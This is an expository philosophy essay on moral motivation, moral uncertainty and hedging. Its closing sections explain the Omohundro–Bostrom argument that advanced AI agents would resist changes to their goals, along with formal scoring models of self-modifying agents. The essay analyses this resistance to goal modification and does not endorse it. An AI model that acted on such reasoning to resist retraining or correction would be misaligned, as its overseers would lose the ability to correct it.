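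Finally, suppose Ana and Ben have a colleague, Clara, who cares directly about equality and the poorest families, and also wants to do what is right. Tenenbaum describes a similar person, Mary, who cares about honesty and her friends' feelings, and who used to think she should always tell the truth. Her friends persuade her that it is sometimes better to lie, so she tells Larry that his juvenile poetry is deep and inspiring. Mary had both direct concerns before and after she changed her mind. Her desire to do what is right used to strengthen her motive to be honest, but it now strengthens her motive to be kind enough to outweigh honesty.

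This is a good answer to Smith's objection, because it shows that conduct can follow judgement even when direct concerns persist. As soon as Clara accepts the argument, her desire to do right can combine with her concern for the poorest families to outweigh her desire for equality. Mary's case does not match Clara's exactly, though, because Mary still thinks that honesty matters, whereas Clara has concluded that equality does not matter in itself and so sees no point in having the desire she must outweigh.

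Tenenbaum's account is also limited when someone comes to value a thing for the first time. Suppose Jane becomes convinced that loyalty to her country helps make acts right, though she never saw any value in it before. She has no direct concern for loyalty that her desire to do right could support, so she may have to act from that desire alone. Tenenbaum finds nothing strange in this, and thinks it would be stranger to insist that a good person must care directly about patriotic acts as soon as she is convinced.

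### Between the two attitudes

James Dreier tried to give externalists a better account of people like Jane. As Bosco explains, Dreier first considered a "morally suggestible" person, who is disposed to acquire a direct desire to do whatever she comes to believe is right. But this model fails when she is uncertain what is right, so Dreier preferred a person with a *second-order desire* (a desire about one's own desires), who wants to want to do what she judges right.

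Dreier compares this to a *maieutic* end (from the Greek for midwifery), which a person achieves by coming to have other ends. Someone who wants a rewarding career may take up medicine and come to care about relieving her patients' suffering. In Zhang's retelling of Dreier's main example, David judges that it is right to stop using chimpanzees in medical research. His second-order desire then produces a direct desire to stop. After that, the new desire needs no help. It can lead him to look for substitutes, or to try to stop other researchers from using chimpanzees. Dreier contrasts two descriptions of what David now wants:

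- David desires that he stop using chimpanzees.
- David desires that he stop using chimpanzees so long as stopping is right.

The first is correct, according to Dreier. The second-order desire helped to cause David's concern but is not part of its content, so David does not seem to be a fetishist. Dreier also thinks that no one could object to the second-order desire itself. A good person who was unsure what makes acts right would surely say that she hoped to be moved by it once she found out.

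Tenenbaum and Zhang criticise this model from opposite sides. Tenenbaum objects that wanting to have a desire does not guarantee having it. Harry Frankfurt described a psychiatrist who wants to crave a drug so that he will know how addicts feel. The craving may not come, however rational he is. Tenenbaum gives the similar example of his own wish to want Brussels sprouts. Dreier could add a mechanism that reliably turns second-order desires into first-order ones, but then he might as well add one that leads straight from moral beliefs to desires.

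Zhang thinks that the model leads to internalism rather than externalism. A person who wants to treat her friends well, keep her promises and avoid hurting anyone has several separate desires, and a second-order desire to want what she judges right would unify them. Zhang concludes that rationality requires her to have this second-order desire. If rationality also requires her to have the desires she wants to have, then every rational person has some motivation to do what she judges right, as internalists believe. The psychiatrist casts doubt on this second requirement, because he lacks a craving he wants to have but does not seem irrational.

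Dreier's model also has trouble explaining how people lose old motives. Since David's desire is not conditional on rightness, it may well survive his next change of mind. If he later decides that some experiments on chimpanzees are justified, he may come to want to do them and still feel his old aversion. Similarly, if Ana had Dreier's second-order desire, she might wish she cared less about the gap between the districts. She could try to care less, perhaps by spending more time with the poorest families, but it might take months.

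Howard's third reading of "wanting to do what is right" comes from the linguist Janet Fodor. Suppose Jules tries a burger with pineapple and yellow hibiscus sauce, and now craves any burger with those ingredients. Only Big Kahuna burgers have them, so he wants a Big Kahuna burger. The *de re* reading does not fit, because he has no particular burger in mind, and neither does the *de dicto* reading, because he does not think of what he wants as a Big Kahuna burger. In the same way, a person might want to do acts of a certain kind because of the features that make them right, without having any particular act in mind or thinking of them as right.

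Howard thinks this desire combines the advantages of the other two. Kant's shopkeeper lacks it because he is honest only for the sake of his business. Someone who has it cares about fairness or honesty directly, so it does not alienate her from what matters. Howard admits that the account depends on a contestable assumption about language, namely that on this reading we can truly say someone wants a certain kind of thing only if the features that explain her desire are the ones that make things belong to that kind.

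But a desire of this sort does not follow a person's beliefs, because whether Ana has it depends on what really makes acts right. If equality does matter, her concern for it is at least part of a desire for what is right, and she may keep that desire even after a bad argument changes her beliefs. Otherwise, on this reading, her concern for equality was never a desire for what is right. Howard's account describes the best kind of moral motivation and was not meant to explain how people with worse motives could acquire it.

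### Why deep commitments change slowly

Carbonell argues that Ana's lingering concern for equality need not be a fault, even though Ana has rejected the argument for it. Carbonell returns to Lillehammer's man, who comes to believe that morality requires him to sacrifice everything he has, and supposes that he has spent years painting watercolours. His commitment to painting consists of habits, skills, emotions and beliefs, and has become part of who he is. Carbonell compares making a fresh decision to choosing a direction for a boat, and changing one's mind to stopping a moving boat and turning it round.

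Carbonell makes three claims about the painter, each stronger than the last. First, we can forgive him if he does not immediately want to give up his art. Second, given human psychology, the most we can ask is that he rely on a desire to do right. Third, it is fitting that painting still attracts him, because that is part of what being committed to it meant. She writes that deep commitments cannot be "instantaneously switched off, nor ought they to be". If he lost all interest in painting in an afternoon, we might wonder how much it had meant to him. The same could be true of a parent or a soldier.

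The third claim seems right about commitments that were good to have, but less obviously right about others. A man who has spent years in a racist movement and then sees that it is wrong may find it hard to stop resenting the people he was taught to hate, but his resentment is not fitting. Carbonell's argument shows that slowness to change is part of deep commitment, but we have reason to welcome that slowness only when the commitment was good to have.

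Carbonell thinks the painter should act on his new judgement even while he still longs to paint, and his desire to do right lets him do so. She calls this role motivational impetus, and it is one of four she gives to the *de dicto* motive. Her example is a driver who has often driven when very short of sleep and now judges that this is wrong. The driver still feels like driving home, but her desire to do what is right can be enough to stop her.

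The *de dicto* motive can also help people reflect on motives they already have. Someone who stops herself from dropping a wrapper might think only "that's littering", or she might also think that littering is wrong. Carbonell sees the second thought as more sophisticated deliberation that strengthens the first. The *de dicto* motive can also govern conflicts between direct concerns. Carbonell imagines a mother who wants to save her daughter from an attacking cheetah and also wants not to harm the cheetah. Few parents would need to think about what is right here, but they might if their concerns for two of their children conflicted. Clara needs the *de dicto* motive when her concern for equality conflicts with her concern for the poorest families.

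A desire to do whatever is right can also motivate someone who does not yet know which option is right. Suppose a voter learns that economists who care about the poor disagree about whether to raise the minimum wage. She has no direct desire to vote either way, but she wants to vote for whatever is right. Once she judges which vote that is, this desire can move her to cast it, even if she has not yet come to care about the policy itself.

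### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

A motive that makes people act on their new judgements is only as good as those judgements. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, discusses an episode in Mark Twain's novel in which Huck does the right thing because he fails to act on his new judgement. Huck has been helping Jim escape from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near free territory, Huck thinks for the first time that he is helping to rob a woman who never harmed him. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off for the shore in a canoe. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. Soon afterwards, two slave hunters ask Huck the colour of his companion on the raft, and he lies and says the man is white.

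Huck thinks he has been weak and wicked. Bennett points out that all the reasons Huck can find support his conscience, and only his feeling for Jim opposes it. If Huck had been like Ben, whose only moral motive is to do what is right, he would have told the men the truth. The truth of internalism would not have guaranteed Jim's safety either. Huck's judgement does move him, at least enough for him to set out in the canoe, and if his desires had become fully coherent with his moral beliefs, he might have lost his sympathy for Jim as well.

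Bennett's opposite case is Heinrich Himmler, who directed the murder of millions of Jews. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised men who had seen hundreds of corpses lying together and had still "remained decent fellows". On Bennett's reading, Himmler felt some human sympathy but overrode it for the sake of his principles, and suffered nausea and stomach convulsions as a result. The evidence comes largely from Himmler's own words and his doctor's reports, so it may be too favorable to him. But if Bennett is right, sympathy won't stop a person who is determined enough to follow bad principles.

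Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck's reluctance is more than a feeling. According to Clarke's *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (2020), she holds that during his journey with Jim, Huck keeps noticing things that show Jim to be a person like himself, though Huck never reflects on them. On this reading, Huck's concern for Jim is a response to evidence that his moral beliefs don't account for.

Clarke argues that the rest of the novel counts against both interpretations. After Jim is captured again, Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him, but they drag out the rescue for three weeks because Tom wants to imitate the escapes in adventure stories. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and they fill his cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. Huck makes practical objections to some of Tom's plans but shows no concern about Jim's pain. Even on the raft,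 he feels sorry for the unknown man who owns Jim's children and not for the children. Clarke concludes that Huck's moral principles often shape his sympathies, so his sympathies cannot be a reliable check on those principles.

This is a serious objection to relying on sympathy in general, though Huck's feeling for Jim did prevent a terrible wrong on the river. Clarke thinks the novel shows the importance of conscious moral deliberation, which Huck gives up after lying to the men, when he resolves to do "whichever come handiest at the time". Bennett also thinks this is a mistake. Huck could have kept the idea of living by principles and changed the principles, but it did not occur to him that his sympathies might be a reason to do so.

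### When to trust reluctance

Bennett does not think people should always act on sympathy. He describes a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. She feels for him, but it might well be wrong to hold on. She seems to differ from Huck in what her principles take into account. She knows her child is frightened and wants the doctor to examine him for his own good, whereas Huck's principles give no weight to what will happen to Jim. Reluctance to accept a moral conclusion therefore deserves more trust when it responds to something the argument has left out.

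Bennett's example of the poet Wilfred Owen, who began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist, fits this pattern. One of Owen's poems describes a man choking to death in a gas attack, and ends by calling it a lie that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. People who taught children this presumably left out what such deaths are like. But a vivid experience can show that something matters without showing that it matters more than everything else. Bennett thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier who saw ghastly things in that war should not have let them turn him into a pacifist.

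The source of the reluctance also matters. Carbonell's painter would find it painful to give up painting whether or not morality required it, so his pain is poor evidence that morality does not require it. Huck's pity for the slave owner is also poor evidence, because he probably would not have felt it had he not grown up thinking that people can be property. His concern for Jim is better evidence, because it arose from their time together and went against what he had learned.

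The consequences of delay also matter. Huck can wait a day and still report Jim, but if he reports him at once, he may never be able to undo it. Slow motives are a useful safeguard in such cases. They do more harm when the delay hurts other people, as it would if Ana spent another year trying to narrow the gap while the poorest families went hungry.

Ana's reluctance could be of either sort. Perhaps she has seen that families who have enough money still have to defer to their rich neighbours, which the argument against equality left out. Then she has good reason to re-examine the argument before giving up a concern that may be sound. But perhaps she has spent ten years trying to narrow the gap and cannot bear to think that the work was pointless. In that case, her concern for equality is keeping her from accepting a good argument, and if she has no desire to do right as such, she may have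 no motive strong enough to overcome it. Clara could hesitate for the same reasons, check whether the argument had left anything out, and then act on her conclusion before her feelings had changed to match. Ben would have switched projects on the first day, which is admirable if the argument was sound.

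## What could move someone to reopen a moral question

Ana, Ben and Clara changed their minds because somebody gave them a good argument. Without it, all three might still believe that equality matters in itself. People often reconsider a long-held belief only if they decide to. In *One Thought Too Few*, Aboodi (2016) argues that in some situations only a *de dicto* desire, a desire to do what is right as such, could reliably lead someone to that decision. Aboodi thinks that a person without this desire may lack a thought she needs, and the title alludes to Bernard Williams's worry about people who have one thought too many.

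The argument assumes that it can be reasonable to doubt an underived moral belief, even a true one. Someone might discover that the belief has an implication she never expected, learn that people whose judgement she trusts reject it, or realise that she last thought about it twenty years ago. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) also argues that people are probably overconfident about ethics. It cites psychology experiments in which people who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time, though nobody can mark moral beliefs right or wrong in the same way.

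### Simona's free afternoon

Aboodi's main example is Simona, a leader who must make a decision next week that could affect many people. The right choice depends on whether equality has value in itself. She has always thought it does, but now she has doubts, and re-examining the belief would probably help her choose better. She will only be able to think properly tomorrow afternoon, and only if she sets the time aside now. She is less sure about whether states can have property rights on the moon, and finds that question more interesting, but it has no bearing on anything she has to do soon.

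Simona should clearly spend the afternoon thinking about whether equality has value in itself, but it is less clear what could motivate her to. Suppose she cares about equality directly, as Ana does. Aboodi asks why she should expect the inquiry to promote equality when she does not know what she will conclude. She will probably do less to promote equality if she concludes that it has no value in itself, and mostly what she would have done anyway if she concludes that it does. Her concern for equality gives her a better reason to spend the afternoon planning how to reduce inequality, or looking for ways equality promotes other things she cares about.

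A different direct concern would not do much to make someone reopen a moral question either. Aboodi imagines Isabel, who wants to minimise suffering and to keep her promises, and who can now prevent some suffering by breaking a promise. Her concern about suffering motivates her to break it. She might decide to regard breaking promises as right whenever it reduces suffering, but she would then have adopted a convenient view without asking whether it was true. To re-examine a belief, she has to want the right answer, or at least a good enough one.

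Aboodi compares two versions of Simona to test whether curiosity about moral truth could be enough to make her reopen a moral question. The conscientious Simona wants to do what is right. The curious Simona only wants to improve her moral views, but whenever they change, her direct concerns change to match. She therefore moves easily from a new belief to a new motive, the step that Smith and his critics argued about. Her difficulty comes earlier, in choosing what to think about, because she is more curious about the moon than about equality, and her curiosity gives her no reason to put equality first. The conscientious Simona can reason that tomorrow is her only chance to think about equality, and that her decision next week depends on it.

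The same problem arises if Simona is sure that equality and happiness both matter but does not know which should take priority when they conflict. Her concern for each favours a different option, but neither concern gives her a reason to weigh equality against happiness fairly.

### Keren's shorter argument

Aboodi developed this case partly to improve on an argument from an unpublished manuscript by Arnon Keren. Keren argues that because we are ignorant of some of our moral obligations, we ought to want to know what they are. Someone who has no desire to do whatever is right either does not want to know her obligations, or wants to know them but has no desire to act on what she learns. Keren concludes that she has a moral failing in either case.

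Aboodi agrees that moral ignorance makes the *de dicto* desire necessary, but finds a gap in the second half of the argument. A person with no general desire to do right might still come to care directly about an obligation when she learns of it, as internalists would expect. The curious Simona is such a person, so Aboodi allows for this possibility and still finds something missing.

Keren's premise is also too broad. Some moral knowledge would not improve anyone's conduct, and people may have no duty to want it. And sometimes people are unsure only about what their basic moral principles imply. A Kantian might be sure that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow, but unsure what this implies about white lies. She can investigate white lies because she wants to follow Kant's principle, even if she has no desire to do whatever is right. She would need another motive only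 if she came to doubt the principle itself.

Smith imagines a voter who gives up his most fundamental values shortly before an election, and asks what makes the voter's motives change after his beliefs do. Aboodi points out that it is usually irresponsible to change one's basic values without trying to find out what is true, especially when a decision depends on them. So Smith also needs to explain what moves a good person to inquire. Aboodi adds that the argument holds even if buck-passing is correct and rightness only sums up other reasons, because Simona would still need some way to care about reasons she has not yet identified.

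A film or a conversation might make people without a *de dicto* desire reconsider their values, as an argument did for Ana. But Aboodi claims that they are badly placed to decide to inquire into the right question at the right time. This claim is partly a challenge to critics, since Aboodi cannot think of any realistic psychology that would make the curious Simona choose well. A critic might suggest that her curiosity grows with the practical stakes, like an engineer's curiosity about a bridge she is about to build. But if Simona is most curious wherever a mistake would be morally worst, she seems to have something very close to a desire to avoid acting wrongly.

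### How broad the motive is

Simona might not think about rightness at all. She might instead want to do whatever fits best with all her values (which Aboodi calls a *coherentist* motive) or whatever good deliberation would recommend (a *procedural* motive). Aboodi counts both as *de dicto*, because "fits best" and "good deliberation" are general evaluative terms that don't specify what to care about. Counting them this way makes it easier, perhaps too easy, to show that Simona needs a *de dicto* desire.

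A desire to do what fits one's values differs from a desire to do what is right. A man with coherent but thoroughly racist values could satisfy the first desire completely and still act terribly. That desire might also give Simona little reason to re-examine equality if it fitted well with everything else she valued, even after people she trusted told her she was wrong. The procedural motive is closer to a desire to do right, because good deliberation could overturn any of her present values. The two are almost the same on Smith's own analysis of rightness, which refers to what we would want if we were fully informed and our desires were fully coherent.

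If Aboodi's conclusion is that good people must care about rightness as such, the broad definition makes the argument look more successful than it is. Aboodi doubts that coherentist and procedural motives would be enough in every case, but does not rule it out. The argument does support the claim that Simona needs a desire to act on the answer to her question, whatever it turns out to be, and Ana's concern for equality cannot serve as that desire.

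The broad definition is not a problem, however, when Aboodi uses it against Smith. If Smith says that there is nothing wrong with wanting to do what good deliberation would recommend, externalists can use this desire to explain why the voter's motives follow his new beliefs, and they no longer have to portray him as a fetishist. If Smith says that this desire is also a fetish, he has to criticize Simona for arranging her afternoon sensibly. Either way, his argument against externalism fails, whatever we call the desire.

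In *The wrong time to aim at what's right*, Aboodi allows that *de dicto* motivation can be less virtuous than another motive for the same right act, but only for two reasons. Acting directly from something like love may be better, as when a man's wife is drowning, or the *de dicto* motive may have practical disadvantages, such as wasting time on reflection. Neither reason applies to Simona, who is not rescuing anyone and has a week to reflect.

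### Martha's dinner

People often have to act before they have finished thinking. *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) gives the example of Martha, who is choosing between steak and tofu and prefers steak. She has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded, without being certain, that it is not wrong. She is certain that eating tofu is permissible. If she orders the tofu in case she is mistaken about meat, she is *hedging* between moral views.

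The Uehiro Centre's blog post *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2012) argues that people in her position should hedge. They may think killing animals for food is probably permissible. But if it is wrong, it is seriously wrong, in the same range as murder, and if it is permissible, there is no comparable moral gain. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe an easier case, in which Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. On one moral view she finds plausible, the risotto is better, and on the other the two dishes are equally good. They think it would clearly be inappropriate, in some sense, for her to choose the foie gras.

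Weatherson rejects hedging, though he admits that his view is not intuitive. He accepts that ordinary risks matter. For example, if Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser, she would be wrong to use an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic, even if it turned out to be sweetener. Martha's case differs because she knows what happens to the cow and is unsure how much it matters, while Carla knows how much her guests matter.

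Weatherson thinks Martha is more like Bruce, who can spend the evening at an art gallery or playing video games with friends. The games would be more fun for Bruce and would strengthen his friendships. He is nearly sure that a good life consists of health, happiness and friendship, but he gives some credence to the view that higher pleasures such as art count for more. He could choose the gallery only out of a desire for his own welfare, whatever that may be. Weatherson finds this desire perverse, because a sensible person wants the things that make up a good life. Similarly, Martha does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, so Weatherson thinks she could refuse the steak only out of concern for morality as such, which he, following Smith, regards as a fetish.

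The comparison may be persuasive partly because so little is at stake for Bruce. Consulting a theory of welfare before playing a video game seems fussy, but it seems less so when a person is deciding whether to give up a career to have children and wonders what would make her life go well.

Weatherson also considers a case that Dan Moller devised in support of taking moral risk seriously. Frank, the dean of a medical school, must choose between two research plans, one of which would save him a little paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee accept the other plan, but four of them think the convenient one is a moral catastrophe. Most people would expect Frank to avoid it. Weatherson replies that the four may know something about the plan's effects that Frank does not, and then he faces an ordinary risk like Carla's. But if Frank knows all the effects, and the four object only because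 they accept a Kantian theory that he rejects, Weatherson thinks he should ignore them.

This reply is less convincing in practice, because Frank can rarely tell which situation he is in. The four might have noticed the importance of an effect that Frank knew about but had never thought about properly. Their alarm would then be a reason for him to look again, even though they had no new facts for him.

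### Refusing the steak for the cow's sake

Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, replies that Martha could refuse the steak out of concern for the cow. She only partly believes that its interests matter, but that could give her some motivation to protect them. Similarly, wanting what a shop sells can move people to drive there even though it may be closed. If you asked Martha why she was having tofu, she would probably say that eating the cow might be wrong. Sepielli thinks this is no evidence of a fetish, because if she said only that she was thinking of the cow, you would assume she was sure that its interests mattered.

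Smith himself seems to agree. In a 2002 paper that Sepielli cites, he held that how strongly a rational person is morally motivated depends on how important she judges something to be and how confident she is. He did not think acting on an uncertain judgement was any more fetishistic than acting on a certain one.

The reply works better for internalists than for externalists, though. If externalism is true, Martha could be fairly confident that cows matter and still feel nothing for them. She would then need some other desire to motivate her to hedge, and a desire to do right is the obvious candidate.

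Martha might instead worry about something more specific than wrongness. Philosophers call words such as "right" and "good" *thin*, because they evaluate something without describing it much, and words such as "cowardly" *thick*, because they do both. Weatherson accepts that people can reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly. Perhaps it is cowardly to eat meat and leave the killing to others, but he thinks such a minor vice would be easy to outweigh. Sepielli replies that Martha might fear she is doing something close to murder, which is also a thick description and much harder to outweigh.

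Even if Martha does act only from a concern for rightness, Sepielli sees nothing objectionable in a person who cares directly about others' welfare when she knows what matters, and aims at doing right when she does not. It is also unclear what better motive is available to her. If she orders the steak without settling her doubts, she is taking what Sepielli calls a "leap of faith", which is hardly more virtuous. And even a bad motive would not show that hedging is wrong, just as a man who saves a swimmer only for the reward is still right to save her.

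*Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons* defends hedging against the fetishism objection, which relies on the view that an act has moral worth only if the person responds to moral reasons. The paper accepts this view but argues that people have special moral reasons when their situation is less than ideal, and that hedging can sometimes be an appropriate response to moral uncertainty.

### Unknown buttons and a shared drug

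MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that Weatherson offers a false choice between caring about rightness and caring about what makes acts right, since a good person can care about both. They think that someone who cares only about the particular things she now believes make acts right is also deficient, because she ought to start caring about new things when she comes to see an act as wrong. This resembles Copp's defence of Dena, so Zhang can again object that rightness does not merit concern.

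Another of their examples is harder for Zhang. You have to press one of two buttons, A or B, and have no idea what either does. On one moral theory, pressing either would be right; on another, pressing A would be right and pressing B wrong, but you do not know why. A conscientious person would press A. She cannot be responding directly to whatever makes pressing B wrong, because she does not know what that is. Zhang could say that this person cares about the unknown harm or injustice itself, not the wrongness. But the person can think of that harm or injustice only as whatever makes the act wrong, so her concern would still be *de dicto* in Aboodi's broad sense.

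The three philosophers also show that a desire to do right has to be sensitive to how wrong an act is. Susan is a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a human's and that it does not matter at all. If perfect health counts as 100, her options produce these amounts of morally important welfare:

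| Option | If chimpanzees do not matter | If they matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| Give it all to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split it | 49 | 98 |
| Give it all to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug seems sensible because it is nearly the best option on both views, but it is not the best on either, so Susan can be certain that it is slightly wrong. If she wanted only to do what is right, and did not care how wrong her act was otherwise, she would never split the drug. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore define a conscientious person as someone who prefers doing right to doing wrong and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. Ben would need this second concern to hedge sensibly.

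### Whether one's own doubts matter

The debate has since become less about motives and more about whether a person's own principles matter at all. In *Normative Externalism* (2019), Weatherson argues that people should live up to the correct moral principles, and that whether they live up to their own is not important. ("Externalism" here means that the standards for judging people do not depend on what they believe, not externalism about motivation.) In a review of the book, *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*, Field (2020) quotes Weatherson's view that one should conform to good principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own".

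Russell (2020), in another review of *Normative Externalism*, describes how far Weatherson takes this. A woman's friend wants help getting a mid- to late-term abortion, and the woman does not know whether such abortions are morally like killing a three-year-old. She could help, report her friend to the authorities, or do nothing. Doing nothing would avoid both the risk of being an accomplice to something like murder and the risk of betraying her friend. Weatherson thinks she should not play it safe in this way, but should help if helping is right and report her friend if reporting is right.

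Russell thinks Weatherson overlooks a middle position, on which a person who acts wrongly is blameless if she did the best she could with the evidence she had and the evidence she ought to have had. This would not excuse Robespierre, who sent many people to the guillotine during the French Revolution, because he ignored the evidence in front of him. By this standard, it matters a great deal whether Simona sets aside her afternoon, because if she makes no effort to find out whether equality matters and then chooses wrongly, she cannot say that she did her best.

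Weatherson also objects that people can disagree about how to hedge. Some philosophers recommend the option most likely to be permissible, and others the one with the highest expected moral value. Someone unsure which advice to follow would need a further rule, and she might be unsure about that too. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that nobody is actually uncertain at every level, if only because the questions soon become too complicated to understand. In *Who's Afraid of Normative Externalism?*, Zoë Johnson King (2022) considers the related problem of what someone should do if she is also unsure whether her moral uncertainty matters.

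### Thinking more because the answer is unclear

Weatherson agrees that moral reflection is a good practice but does not think it requires a desire to do right as such. He says that when we reflect, we are trying to organise our values and reconcile them where they conflict. Sepielli doubts that this avoids the supposed fetish, because a wish to organise one's values seems as remote from the welfare of friends and strangers as a wish to find out what is good. Aboodi adds that if the wish to reconcile one's values is innocent, Martha could have an innocent motive for ordering tofu. She might think that eating meat probably fits her values but see a serious chance that it does not.

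Sepielli's main complaint is that Weatherson cannot explain why uncertainty itself is a reason to inquire. For example, scientists do not yet know how DHA, a fatty acid found in fish, affects health. In one sense, only the researchers with false views need to do more work, since the others are already right, but in another sense they all do, because the question is still open. Sepielli thinks the same is true of hard moral questions, such as what justice requires in war. Simona should re-examine equality even if equality does matter, because she has good reason to be unsure.

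MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord make a similar point about Susan. Suppose she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought for a long time about the welfare of humans and chimpanzees and can explain her conclusions. It seems obvious that she should buy it. But whichever moral view is correct, it would be better still to give the drug to the right patient and keep the $5. So if Susan ought to do only what is in fact right, she ought not to buy the letter. They suppose that she will forget the whole episode, to rule out the reply that moral knowledge would be useful to her later.

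Susan's choice also shows why inquiry is harder to explain than hedging without appealing to a *de dicto* desire. Caring a little about Charlotte might be enough to make her split the drug, but it would not give her an impartial reason to buy the letter, which might persuade her that chimpanzees do not matter. If she cared only about Charlotte, she would want to read the letter only if she expected it to favour Charlotte.

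## The argument that agents should resist changes to their values

A person who cares only about Charlotte has a reason to avoid a letter that might change her mind. Writers on artificial intelligence have reached a much more general conclusion by similar reasoning. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their *utility functions* from modification. A utility function ranks outcomes by how desirable they are to the agent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency to preserve goals "goal-content integrity".

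### The argument step by step

The argument is about final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake:

1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the future as well as the present.
2. It chooses whatever it expects to serve that goal best.
3. It will still be acting later, and what it does then will depend on the goals it has then.
4. So its present goal is more likely to be achieved if it still has that goal later.
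5. So it has a reason now to prevent the goal from changing.

The usual illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows that if he took it, he would probably kill people and be glad that he had. He refuses because, when he makes the decision, he still wants people to live. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a short talk based on the paper, Omohundro gives a similar example of a machine that loves books. It might accept a suggestion from an arsonist and end up with the goal of burning them.

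Gandhi's refusal is persuasive partly because most of us share his values, and because he presumably thinks killing is wrong, which is a moral reason to refuse the pill. Neither of these is a premise of the argument. One of Bostrom's imaginary machines has only one final goal, to count the grains of sand on Boracay. It would have the same instrumental reason as Gandhi to refuse if somebody offered to change its goal to counting leaves. Himmler would have had the same reason to refuse a pill that would make him humane.

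The agent does not need to feel attached to its goal either. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. An agent might protect its goal for the same kind of reason, and might not care about its own survival. A program that can copy itself could accept the deletion of the original as long as a copy with the same goal carried on. Bostrom therefore thinks goal preservation is in a sense more fundamental than self-preservation.

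Under this argument, agents can still change their subgoals, and they will want to whenever they learn something useful. Ana can drop a scheme that does not work and keep the same final goal.

The premises also apply equally whether a pill or a good argument changes an agent's values. If Ana wants only to narrow the gap between the districts, a change in her values is equally bad either way, because she will no longer work to narrow it. If she can foresee that a colleague's argument will persuade her, she has the same kind of reason to leave the room as Gandhi has to refuse the pill.

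### When a change would serve the goal

Bostrom does not claim that agents will always keep their final goals. He describes four circumstances in which an agent might deliberately change them:

- Other agents can see its goals. If they do not trust it to keep its side of a bargain, it may benefit from making the keeping of its promises a final goal and letting them check that it has done so.
- Other agents care what its goals are, and it has a reason to please or frustrate them.
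- It has preferences about its own goals. For example, it might want to become the type of agent that is motivated by compassion.
- Part of its utility function is expensive to store or process and will hardly ever affect a decision, so it does better to delete that part.

Omohundro also mentions the resources needed to store an agent's values, and a less friendly version of the bargaining case, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent might give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even if retaliating would do it great harm, and then reveal this desire to its rivals. Rivals who believe the agent has this desire may leave it alone.

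These exceptions follow from the same reasoning as the conclusion that agents keep their goals. Suppose a rich donor offers to pay for schools and clinics in all the poor districts if Ana takes a drug that will make her care only about opera. The schools and clinics would narrow the gap more than she could in her whole career. Ana's concern for equality is a reason to take the drug, even though the drug will remove it. So the reason to preserve a goal is *defeasible*, meaning that other considerations, including the goal itself, can outweigh it.

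An agent also has less reason to resist a change in its values if it can arrange for its work to continue after the change. If Ana knew she was about to stop caring about equality, she could set up an irrevocable monthly payment to the charity. The third premise would then be partly false, because some of what happened later would not depend on what she wanted by that time.

Preferences about one's own goals may be the most important exception for humans. Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child. They may not like children much, but they expect to come to value the child for its own sake. They may already want to be people who care about someone in that way, or they may want the experience and social role of a parent, which bring the change in values with them. Either way, they can foresee a large change in what they care about and still choose it for reasons they have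 now.

Such a preference does not make a person open to every change. Someone who wants to become more compassionate has a reason to seek out experiences that would make her so, and an equally good reason to avoid those that would harden her.

### Two ways to score the future

The argument assumes that an agent judges the future by the values it has now. A short formula makes this assumption explicit. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, and let *V*ₜ be a function that scores states by the values the agent has at that time. *V*₀ then scores them by its present values. *E* stands for the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability, and Σₜ means that we add up the scores for all times. An agent might choose whatever maximises either of these totals:

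- Fixed scoring: *E*[Σₜ *V*₀(*s*ₜ)]
- Moving scoring: *E*[Σₜ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)]

An agent with fixed scoring uses its present values to judge every future moment, including moments when it will have different values, while an agent with moving scoring judges each moment by the values it will have then.

Suppose an agent can spend ten years working on a project it values, and each of those years would score 0.6 by its present values. It could instead adopt new values that give every possible state of the world a score of 1, and then stop working. Each year without the work would score only 0.1 by its old values.

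| Choice | Total by fixed scoring | Total by moving scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its values and work | 6 | 6 |
| Adopt the easy values and stop | 1 | 10 |

The agent with fixed scoring keeps its values, as the goal-preservation argument predicts. The agent with moving scoring gives up its values for ones that are easy to satisfy, and it would do this even if it had excellent reasons for its old ones. It would then not want to change again, because it could not get a higher score. Neither agent is open-minded in the way a person is when she gives up a conviction because she has heard a better argument.

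### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out the consequences of such scoring rules mathematically. In its model, an agent repeatedly acts and then observes the result. With each action, the agent does something in the world and also selects the utility function or the *policy* (a complete rule for choosing actions) that it will use at the next step. The agent can therefore change itself in any way at every step, which makes self-modification much easier than it would be in practice.

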